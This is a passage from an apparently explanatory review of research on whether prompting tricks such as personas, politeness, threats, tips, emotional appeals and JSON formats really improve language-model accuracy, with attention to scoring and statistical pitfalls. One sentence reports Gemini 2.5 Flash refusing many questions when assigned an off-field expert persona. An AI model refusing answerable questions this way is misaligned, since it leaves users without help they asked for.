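These mistakes matter more when they affect one prompt more than the other, which can happen because many prompting rules change how a model lays out its answers. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with either prompt, but the program recognizes 86% of the correct answers with the old prompt and 96% with the new one because the new answers are tidier. The measured scores are then 69% and 77%, an 8-point gain even though the model is no more accurate. Testing on more questions would only make this false gain look more certain.

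Changing only how answers are extracted can produce larger shifts. Singh applied two different extraction filters to the same replies from one model to a set of school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy was 23.2% with one filter and 56.6% with the other. This result comes from a single model on a single benchmark.

When there is no single right answer, researchers often ask another language model to judge which of two replies is better. Such judges tend to favor longer replies. If a judge chooses the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time, an instruction that only makes replies longer would win about 300 of 500 comparisons. Flipping a fair coin 500 times would give a split at least that uneven about once in 100,000 tries, so the result would look like strong evidence that the instruction improves replies.

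The choice of judge also adds uncertainty that ordinary error bars leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) accounted for the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as it seemed.

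Test questions that a model saw in training cause a different kind of error. Suppose a model would score 60% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, but a new fine-tuning dataset happens to contain 50 of them. If the model memorizes those 50 answers, it gets about 20 more questions right and gains two percentage points without becoming any better at the task. When two prompts are tested on the same model, a leak is more likely to raise both scores than to favor one, but it can still mislead people about how the prompts will perform on new questions.

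### Floors and ceilings

A technique that works can also appear useless if the model already scores near the maximum on the test. A sentence that corrected one in five of a model's mistakes would be impressive, but it would raise a score of 95% only to 96%, compared with 60% to 68% for a weaker model. On a 50-question test, one percentage point is half a question. *AutoTuneBench* describes comparisons on such saturated tasks as coin flips and recommends checking for room to improve before starting. Hu and Tang ran into this problem with GEPA, which produced no real gain on school mathematics problems that the model already got 95% right.

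This makes it easy to misjudge why a technique has stopped helping. The sentence in this example corrects mistakes equally well in both models, but a tester could conclude that it works only on weak models or that it no longer works. Telling these explanations apart requires harder questions, on which the stronger model also makes plenty of mistakes.

A test may also be so hard that the model fails almost every question with either prompt. If it gets one answer in 50 right with the old prompt and two with the new one, the score has risen by two percentage points. That is well within chance, but it could accurately be reported as a 100% improvement. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses still gets about a quarter of the answers right. If it is guessing with both prompts, any difference between their scores is noise.

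### What people publish and remember

Suppose 100 people each test the useless sentence properly, with enough questions, a fair baseline and the usual 5% threshold for significance. About 95 will find no significant effect, two or three will find a significant gain, and two or three a significant loss. If only those who found a gain write about it, readers see two or three independent tests that agree and no evidence against the sentence. This is publication bias, which Vaugrante and colleagues list among the causes of psychology's replication crisis.

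Testing prompts takes so little time and money that one person can do much the same thing alone. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology research, notes that the cost of collecting data limits how much researchers can explore with human participants. With a model, they can quickly try many prompts, settings and ways of extracting the answers. Unless they report how many they tried, readers can't tell whether a result came from a planned test or was the luckiest of fifty attempts.

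Personal experience is biased too, mainly because people usually try tricks after a failure. A user gets a bad answer, adds "take a deep breath" and asks again. If the model gets that kind of question right 60% of the time, the second attempt will succeed about 60% of the time even if the added sentence does nothing. The user will probably remember the success and has little reason to check whether asking again without the sentence would have worked as well. People also seldom add the sentence to a prompt that has just worked, so they rarely see a good answer turn bad after adding it.

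### How common these mistakes are

Machine learning had most of these problems before large language models existed. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained that authors often proposed many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes only one change had produced the gain. They also noted that peer review rewards technical novelty. That gives researchers a reason to credit a new method for a gain that may have come from careful tuning.

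*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-examined four years of work on training networks to recognize similar images. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of older methods. But one widely cited paper had used a newer base network than its competitors. On a standard set of bird photographs, that network scored 48.7 before any special training, compared with 41.1 for the older one. Most papers had also reported the best test-set score reached during training. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned the methods properly under equal conditions, most performed about the same, and the paper called the real improvements over time "marginal at best".

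In *Measuring what Matters*, the broadest count for language models, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with a team of 29 expert reviewers. Only 16% of the papers used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. The figure is approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. It covers new benchmarks rather than tests of prompting or training rules, but people later use those benchmarks to test the rules.

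Smaller audits from 2026 found similar gaps. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) examined one young research area and found that 12 of 27 papers gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. At least seven changed something, such as the design, the metric or a threshold, after evaluating the model. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and five came with too little information for anyone to assess the numbers. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and some of the compressed models may well be as good as the originals.

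## How much do results change when only the wording or layout changes?

Tests of prompting rules compare one wording with another, and two wordings can give different scores even if neither contains a useful rule. Researchers use the term "prompt sensitivity" for how much a model's answers or scores change when the wording or layout of the prompt changes but the task does not. If replacing a colon with a dash can raise a score by five points, a five-point gain from adding "you are an expert" is weak evidence that mentioning expertise helped.

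In an early study, *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu and colleagues tested prompts that show a model a few solved examples before the question, changing only the order of the examples. Depending on the order, models of the GPT-3 generation ranged from little better than guessing to nearly as good as the best systems of the time at classifying text. An order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another.

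In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, for example by replacing "Passage:" with "PASSAGE" or a line break with a space. Their method, FormatSpread, samples plausible layouts for a task from a set of rules, tries each on a few questions, and uses the rest of a fixed budget mainly on the ones that look best or worst. It then reports the spread, which is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts in the sample. The largest spread was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B, but the median was 7.5. The spread tends to grow as more layouts are sampled, so it shows how bad an unlucky choice can be rather than the effect of a typical change, which is much smaller.

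Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction and found that the models' ranking depended on the paraphrase. They recommended scoring every model over many prompts. A company tuning a prompt for one product may care about a model's best score across those prompts, while someone comparing models for general use needs the average.

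*POSIX* (2024) proposes an index that measures how much the probability of a model's answer to one wording changes under another wording with the same intent. The index doesn't use accuracy, and it can reveal instability that an average score hides, though users will only notice this instability if the answer changes too.

### Large swings on single questions

The difference between single answers and average scores is clearest in a test from the Wharton School. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. They asked each question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question."

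GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "Please" on one question and 63 points less often on another. These are the most extreme of 198 questions, which exaggerates the gaps a little, but gaps this large in 100 tries per prompt are not chance. Over the whole test, the differences nearly cancelled out. When a question counted as passed if GPT-4o got it right at least 51 times out of 100, the two prompts' scores differed by 4 points, which could be due to chance. When passing required 100 correct answers out of 100, the scores were identical.

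A likely explanation is that the model gives two options almost equal probability on some questions, so any small change in the prompt can change its answer. The politeness of the change may be irrelevant.

A careful user can mistake a useless trick for one that works. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time with the user's old prompt and 81% of the time with the new one. Someone who tries each prompt five times will typically see one correct answer with the old prompt and four with the new one, and will probably see something similar the next day. The improvement is repeatable because the new prompt really is better for that question. But it may be just as much worse on the next question, and the user can only find that out by testing many different questions.

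The scores also depended heavily on the pass mark. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o beat the 25% expected from guessing by about 22 points when passing a question required 51 correct answers out of 100, by 11 points when it required 90, and by only 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance, when it required all 100. The 25% baseline is harsh at that last mark, because a student who guessed afresh each time would pass almost no questions, and only one who picked a letter and stuck to it would pass a quarter of them.

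The pass mark even affects whether one of the prompting rules appears to work. Removing the standard prompt's instruction on how to phrase the final answer lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1 points at the strictest pass mark. At the 51% mark, removing it lowered one model's score and raised the other's by 1.5 points, and neither change was significant. Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is consistently important, but their results support this only for people who need the same correct answer nearly every time. Some of the drop at the strictest mark could also come from the scoring, since a program that misread one reply in a hundred would mark the whole question as failed.

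### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring produced much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates paraphrased by GPT-4o, and compared two kinds of scoring.

The older kind of scoring is common in sensitivity research. For multiple-choice questions, the scoring program counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without reading a reply. This can go wrong if the model was about to begin its reply with "The", since the probabilities of "A" and "B" may then be tiny and their order almost meaningless. For open questions, a program uses fixed patterns to extract the answer from the reply. The alternative to both methods is a judge model, in this case Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decides whether the whole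 reply means the same as the reference answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates when a program compared probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the language model was the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, though, a program that could recognize equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

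Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict every time. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% did, so Gemma 2 answered about half of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Hua and colleagues read the overall agreement as evidence that templates have minimal effect on correctness, which seems too strong for GPQA. The Wharton result fits better with the conclusion that rewording changes many answers to hard questions but barely changes the average score.

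Their finding also doesn't refute Sclar's. They tested newer models on sensible paraphrases by GPT-4o, which is a milder test than searching for the worst possible layout.

Models from 2026 appear steadier still, at least in the one well-controlled test of them covered here. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, such as whether "fields" meant farmland or open plains. Normally the most common sense was listed first, and it was correct 61.6% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the options, the first one was correct only 25.2% of the time, yet the accuracy of five setups, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by an average of 0.23 points. Only Claude Opus 4.8's drop, 0.76 points, was clearly larger than chance would explain. The models chose the same sense under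 both orders about 96% of the time. Since they scored around 95%, few questions were hard enough for the order to matter, and a harder test might well show larger changes.

Small models are probably more sensitive to changes in wording or layout. In *The Brittle Compass*, Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues (2025) removed the task description from a prompt for labeling Slovak texts about migration but kept the examples. GPT-4o's score fell by 1.4% and GPT-4o mini's by 24%. This evidence is indirect because deleting instructions, unlike rewording them, removes information.

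### Prompts that nobody would write

It is hard to predict which wording will work best with a model. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but can't reliably tell which will be most effective. The alternative is to test many wordings and keep the best, which is sometimes a strange one.

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, had models rewrite their own prompts for school mathematics problems. For Llama 2 70B, the best prompt on a set of 50 problems was a request for help steering a ship through turbulence, with the start of the answer written as a captain's log in the style of *Star Trek*. On a set of 100 problems, the best prompt resembled a political thriller.

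In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched only for prompts unrelated to the task. A language model wrote 24 system prompts based on themes such as a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice. A filter rejected any that contained task-related words, such as "equation" and "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers tested the rest, gave the best five back to the model as a starting point for 24 more, and did this three times. They chose the best prompt on one set of questions and scored it on another, so the selection didn't inflate its scores.

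With these irrelevant prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks. The best of seven well-known prompting techniques reached 60.1%, and PromptWizard, an optimizer that writes relevant instructions, reached 68.0%. OLMo-3-7B did about as well with irrelevant prompts as with PromptWizard. Two smaller models did slightly worse with irrelevant prompts than with the best standard technique.

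The main comparison has no plain prompt as a baseline, so it can't show whether the irrelevant prompts helped or the standard techniques hurt. Qwen3.5-27B solved 47 to 83% of a set of school mathematics problems with the standard techniques and 92% with an irrelevant prompt. The lower scores are surprisingly poor for such a capable model, which suggests that the standard prompts hurt its performance or that the scoring missed some correct answers. The comparison also used only one wording of each standard technique, while the search could try up to 96 prompts.

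Another experiment makes it doubtful that the irrelevant stories themselves caused the effect. The researchers searched for prompts made mostly of meaningless characters, with just enough English to specify the answer format. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with the gibberish prompts and 54.4% with the readable irrelevant ones.

The prompts also transferred poorly. OLMo-3-7B got 90% of the school mathematics problems right with the prompt found for them, but 14% with the one found for medical questions. With the medical prompt, the smallest Qwen model scored 0.1% on the same problems, probably because the prompt asked for the wrong kind of answer. The medical test is multiple-choice, while the mathematics problems need a number. Prompts transferred much better between the two mathematics benchmarks.

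Searching for a single irrelevant prompt to use on all seven benchmarks produced an equally good average on Qwen3.5-27B and worse averages on the other three models. A prompt from such a search can therefore be useful for the model and task it was found on. But the *Star Trek* result doesn't justify a general rule such as "talk to the model like a starship captain", because that prompt was the best one found in a single search, with one model, on 50 problems.

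Tuning prompts can also change which model looks best. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, optimized the instructions separately for each of five models from 2024 and compared the rankings before and after on eight datasets. The average Kendall's tau was 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical, around 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With only five models and one optimization run for each, some close rivals may have swapped places by chance. Still, someone who tests a new model with a prompt tuned for the old one may give the old model an advantage.

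### Does asking for JSON make answers worse?

People often warn that asking for JSON makes models reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known source of this warning. It compared free text with requests for a format and with JSON mode, a setting that restricts what the model can output. The study tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and used a language model to extract the final answers.

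Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 76% with free text to 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it ruled out invalid answers.

Some of the losses had mundane causes. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always gave the answer before the reasoning, so it never worked through the problem first. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23% on school mathematics with a JSON schema, but 60% of its JSON replies contained parsing errors. Tam and colleagues say parsing errors were not the main reason for the losses. That is convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose JSON was almost always readable, but not for Claude 3 Haiku.

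The developers of Outlines, a library that makes models follow a format, replied in November 2024 with Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that the free-text and JSON prompts were different. One JSON prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, give a schema or mention JSON. Kurt also showed how much the free-text results depended on lenient answer extraction. On one set of recorded answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam's team used, and 61% with a few hand-written patterns.

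Kurt then reran three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and the structured answers scored 1 to 4 points higher than the unstructured ones. He showed that a bad prompt can make JSON look far more harmful than it is. His results are weaker evidence for his conclusion that structured generation improves performance, because he used one model and no significance tests. On the last-letter task, which has 150 test questions, 4 points is about six answers. His company, dottxt, also sells a structured-output service.

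Later studies separate two methods that the original comparison mixed together, asking for JSON, which changes the prompt, and constrained decoding, which leaves the prompt alone and blocks every token that would break the format as the model writes. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions, blocking alone can't reduce the chance of a correct final answer. The probability of the correct answer with blocking is P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …), where P is its probability without blocking and each Z is the share of probability on permitted tokens at one step towards it. No Z can be greater than 1, so the result is at least P.

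For example, suppose the answer is a single letter, and the model gives the right letter a probability of 60%, the wrong letters 25% and invalid words 15%. Blocking the invalid words raises the chance of the right letter to 60/85, or 71%. The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer and that the reasoning before it stays the same, so it doesn't cover a format that leaves the model no room to reason. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved 60% of hard mathematics problems in free text, 34% when the prompt contained a long JSON schema, and 10% when it had to reply with a function call, because it then left out the reasoning.

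The experiments disagree about how much harm the blocking does. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models with four formats. Requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that enforcement did no harm when the prompt and expected format were kept the same. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The request alone changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points.

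Differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if it is in the wrong format, so enforcing a format raises scores by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers, which leaves less for enforcement to improve. The choice of model clearly matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 1 to 3 points on average when Lee's team requested a format. Enforcing JSON did not lower their average scores, but enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points.

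The loss can also be small. Philippov and colleagues started with a short prompt that asked for the number of the correct word sense, and changed only the reply format, from a bare number to a JSON object containing it. Scores fell by 1.14 points for Gemma 4 26B and 0.82 points for Gemma 4 31B. With 4,861 questions, that is about 55 and 40 answers, which is probably more than chance. In a longer prompt with more context, however, dropping JSON made almost no difference to the 31B model, so the ablation doesn't give a single figure for the effect of JSON, even on one model.

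The claim that JSON makes models reason worse therefore holds for many small and open-weight models, particularly when the format leaves no room for reasoning, but much less for recent closed ones. The usual remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text before it fills in the answer, either in the first field of the JSON or in a separate step. Lee and colleagues found that using a separate step recovered most of the lost accuracy. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a system whose JSON began with free-text reasoning fields scored about as well as, or slightly better than, ordinary step-by-step answering, though the two differed in more than their format.

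## Do personas, politeness, threats and tips make answers more accurate?

Many popular prompting rules add claims that give the model no information about the task, such as that it is an expert, that the user's career depends on the answer, or that a correct reply will earn a tip. A request for JSON, by contrast, at least specifies the format of the answer.

### Emotional appeals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They wrote eleven sentences based on psychological theories of motivation, such as "This is very important to my career" and "You'd better be sure", and added them to the prompts for 45 tasks. They tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, and reported a relative gain of 115% on 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of hard problems for language models.

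The scores behind that number are low. On the scale used for BIG-Bench, 0 means guessing and 100 means the level of a human expert. With prompts written by people, the six models averaged 10.16, and the best emotional sentence raised this to 11.92, a gain of 17%. With prompts written by an automatic tool, the average rose from 2.39 to 7.47, a gain of 213%. The headline figure of 115% is the mean of these two gains. Most of it therefore comes from the machine-written prompts, where the starting score was so low that adding about five points roughly tripled it. GPT-4 averaged 14.67 when emotional sentences were added to the machine-written prompts, but 22.69 with the human-written prompts and no emotional sentences.

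Picking the best sentence inflated the figure further. Vaugrante and colleagues averaged over all eleven sentences and got a gain of 4.42% on the BIG-Bench tasks and 2.58% across all benchmarks. Both figures match the results for human-written prompts only. Including the machine-written prompts in the same way raises the BIG-Bench gain to about 61%, so the recomputation leaves out part of what Li's team measured. The recomputation is still the better guide for someone who already has a sensible prompt, for whom the 4.42% gain means less than half a point out of 100.

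Critics have also understated the size of the original experiment. Joshi and colleagues write that the claim came from 13 to 20 items, and Vaugrante's team criticizes the study for using only 45 tasks. But each task is a set of questions, and Li's lists contain 100 questions for most tasks and 15 to 25 for a few. The sample size was reasonable, and the problem was how the paper summarized the results.

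Some of the sentences also contain more than an emotional appeal. In the one that worked best on BIG-Bench, the user asks for a confidence score and a short explanation before mentioning their career. Asking for an explanation could improve an answer without any emotional appeal. The same problem affects a study in which 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 open questions. They scored answers to the emotional prompts 10.9% higher on average for quality, truthfulness and responsibility. Several of the published examples contain a confidence score and a numbered list of reasons, which suggests the raters were partly rewarding the explanation.

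On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, adding emotional sentences to the prompt raised Vicuna's share of truthful answers from 77% to 82% on average. But its share of informative answers fell from 32% to 5%, and an answer that says almost nothing can still count as truthful.

When Vaugrante's team tried the sentences on newer models, accuracy rose by an insignificant 1%. Joshi's team then ran a much larger test on five frontier models from 2026 to compare two theories that predict opposite results. If praise makes a model eager to please, positive wording should lower accuracy, and if models do worse under stress, threats should lower it. The researchers fixed four hypotheses in advance and used questions from four reasoning benchmarks, running 12,000 trials with positive wording, 12,000 with negative and 4,000 with neutral.

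Positive wording beat negative wording by 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to +0.42. The interval excludes a difference of even half a point, whereas earlier studies had reported 2 to 5. The comparison with neutral wording is more relevant to EmotionPrompt. The models got 88.9% right with neutral prompts and 1.3 to 1.4 points less with either positive or negative wording. After correction for testing several hypotheses, the p-value is about 0.06, so the loss may be chance, but a useful gain looks unlikely. A control with irrelevant, unemotional text suggested that the extra words merely distract the models. The researchers treat this control as exploratory because they added it after seeing the main result.

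Patel and Liang (2026), however, report in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that positive emotional wording made answers more accurate and less toxic. It also made the model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Joshi compared positive and negative wording directly and found no sign of the gain in accuracy.

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) may help reconcile such findings. The researchers put a short sentence expressing one of six emotions, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before questions from six benchmarks. Most scores barely changed. On school mathematics problems, every change was smaller than two points. On medical questions, it made little difference whether the emotional wording was stronger or whether people wrote the sentences instead of GPT-4o. The effects varied most on questions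 about social situations, where emotion might matter, but no emotion helped consistently. Rewriting the whole mathematics problem in an emotional style lowered scores more, by 1 to 8 points, perhaps because it made the problem harder to follow.

Zhao's team concludes that emotional tone is a weak signal whose effect depends on the input. To exploit it, they trained a small network to select an emotion for each question, and it did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five benchmarks where they tried it. But the average is an easy baseline. They trained the network on questions from the same benchmark, so it could have beaten the average by learning which single emotion suited that benchmark and using it every time. Comparing the network with the best fixed emotion, chosen on the same training questions, would show whether the choice needs to change from question to question.

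### Threats and tips

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them." *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and two Gemini Flash models. It compared a plain prompt with eight others, including threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and offers of a thousand-dollar or trillion-dollar tip. The models answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered each question 25 times with each prompt.

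Eight prompts and five models make 40 comparisons per benchmark, of which about two would be significant by chance. Five comparisons were significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, but most of the effects were small and they had no consistent direction. For instance, the EmotionPrompt sentence about the user's career changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's GPQA score by 4 points. A few effects were clearly real but unrelated to motivation. One prompt was an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed, and the Gemini models sometimes replied to the email instead of answering the question.

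By contrast, one prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by nearly ten points. It opens by calling the model an expert at academic questions, then says that the model's mother has cancer, that its predecessor was killed for not checking its work, and that it will earn a billion dollars for a good job. In a later experiment by the same group, described below, plain expert personas raised this model's MMLU-Pro score by a similar amount, so the story and the promised money may have contributed nothing. Only testing the prompt with parts removed could settle that. The other four models did not show a similar gain from the prompt.

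As with "Please", scores on single questions changed much more than the averages, rising by up to 36 points and falling by up to 35. All five models are now old. The negative wording that Joshi's team tried on 2026 models is the closest to a newer test of threats, and there appears to be no comparable test of tips.

### Expert personas

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all recommend giving models a role. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's advice to "assign a role", Anthropic's template for an expert tax analyst and OpenAI's suggestion of "a world-class Python developer". The usual argument that roles improve accuracy is that a model has learned from text by many kinds of people, so naming an expert should steer it toward text in which correct answers are common. This is plausible, but it assumes that the model would otherwise imitate someone less competent.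 Developers have already trained current models to give good answers, so a persona may add little. Anthropic's stated reason for using roles is a focus on behavior and tone, which doesn't depend on this argument.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of accuracy in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tried 162 roles, from lawyer and ecologist to mother and friend, on 2,410 factual questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. They used models from four open families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't, which may be why the advice to assign a role seems right to people who compare a good role with a bad one but never try the prompt without a role.

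Zheng's team also found that accuracy rises considerably if one picks the best role for each question after seeing the answers. With 162 roles, though, at least one will often produce the right answer by luck. If roles had systematic effects, it should be possible to predict the best one in advance, but the selection methods the team tried were often no better than choosing at random.

Basil's team tested newer models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions, again with 25 attempts at each. On GPQA, no expert persona reliably helped any model, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which raised its score by 9.8 points. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. The exception was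 Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 8.9 points with an engineering expert persona. Both gains are probably quirks of individual models, and Basil's team treats them that way.

The Wharton baseline already included a persona of sorts, since its standard system prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant". This could hide a benefit that any flattering role provides. Zheng's experiment makes that unlikely, because its baseline contained only the question.

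Personas can also lower accuracy. In Basil's test, several models did worse in roles that implied ignorance, such as a toddler or a layperson. When assigned the role of an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts per question on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. This matters for products that use one fixed persona, such as a tax adviser, to answer all kinds of questions.

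Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas reduced accuracy even when the expertise suited the question. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small Mistral model correctly worked out the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given a mathematician's persona. They suggest that a persona pushes the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. That would explain why longer personas reduced accuracy more, but distraction by irrelevant text would also explain it.

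*Principled Personas* (2025) is more favorable, reporting that expert personas often improved performance or left it unchanged, and only occasionally harmed it. Irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a favorite color, frequently made results worse, even with the largest models. The disagreement with Hu's team is partly about which tasks and models to count. Neither result supports adding an expert persona to every factual question, and both suggest that any persona should be short.

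### What personas do change

A persona could still be useful for its effect on style. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas changed the models' behavior more than the paraphrases did, both on factual questions and on questions about beliefs and values. So a persona has more effect than an arbitrary change of wording, but the effect isn't reliably an improvement.

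In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions, with and without an expert role, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With a generic expert role, accuracy stayed at 4.05, while depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.82 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72. Carefully matched roles increased depth further, reduced clarity further and made the answers longer. They did slightly better than no role when people wanted advice, for instance about chest pain, and worse when people wanted a concept explained. These differences were about a tenth of a point, small enough that many users wouldn't notice them.

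The most recent study, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found larger changes. It took real conversations in which users had assigned a role and made a second version of each request without the role. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one example, a request for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain injuries got a generic program when no role was given. With "as a data scientist" included, the answer dealt with the rarity of sepsis in the data and warned that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous for these patients.

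Personas raised the score for expert depth, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen3.5 models, 11 in Gemini 3 Flash and 8 in GPT-5.4. The scores of Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, though Claude's answers gave slightly less complete procedures. The gains in depth remained after Ji's team controlled for answer length, and judge models from three other companies also gave higher depth scores. The judges' scores conflicted on whether personas made the answers more correct.

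Roles made the models worse at following exact instructions. Ji's team added the same checkable demands to both versions of each request, such as a fixed number of sentences or a ban on commas, and used a program to check the replies. Roles lowered the share of replies that met the demands by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. That is a surprisingly large effect for a few words, and another team needs to replicate it. If the result is confirmed, it is a good reason not to put a persona in a prompt whose output another program has to read.

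Hu's team reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that personas improve how well a model follows a requested format. They had a judge model grade the whole answer. For example, an email written with a persona scored 9 out of 10 instead of 7, with a subject line and a numbered list of points for feedback added. A judge model may well score an answer higher for looking professional, which a program that counts sentences would not do. Both findings could be right, because a tidier answer can still break the rules the user set.

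### Politeness and rudeness

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were ruder. Dobariya and Kumar asked it 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "Hey gofer, figure this out." Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for the most polite version to 84.8% for the rudest.

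On a 50-question test, a four-point difference is two questions. If two tones gave different results on only two questions, both questions would favor the same tone half the time by chance. The paper nevertheless reports very small p-values because its analysis treats the ten runs of each version as the sample, which mistakenly counts repeats as new evidence. ChatGPT also wrote the questions and an answer key for all 250 versions, and a single error in the key could move a tone's score by two points.

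The steady rise disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Mind Your Tone*, put the same questions to GPT-4o again in February 2026. It scored 82.2% with the most polite version and 82.6% with the rudest, a difference of a fifth of a question, and scored lowest with the neutral version. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 8 points higher with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, but about 4 points lower with very rude prompts on a larger set of 570 MMLU questions.

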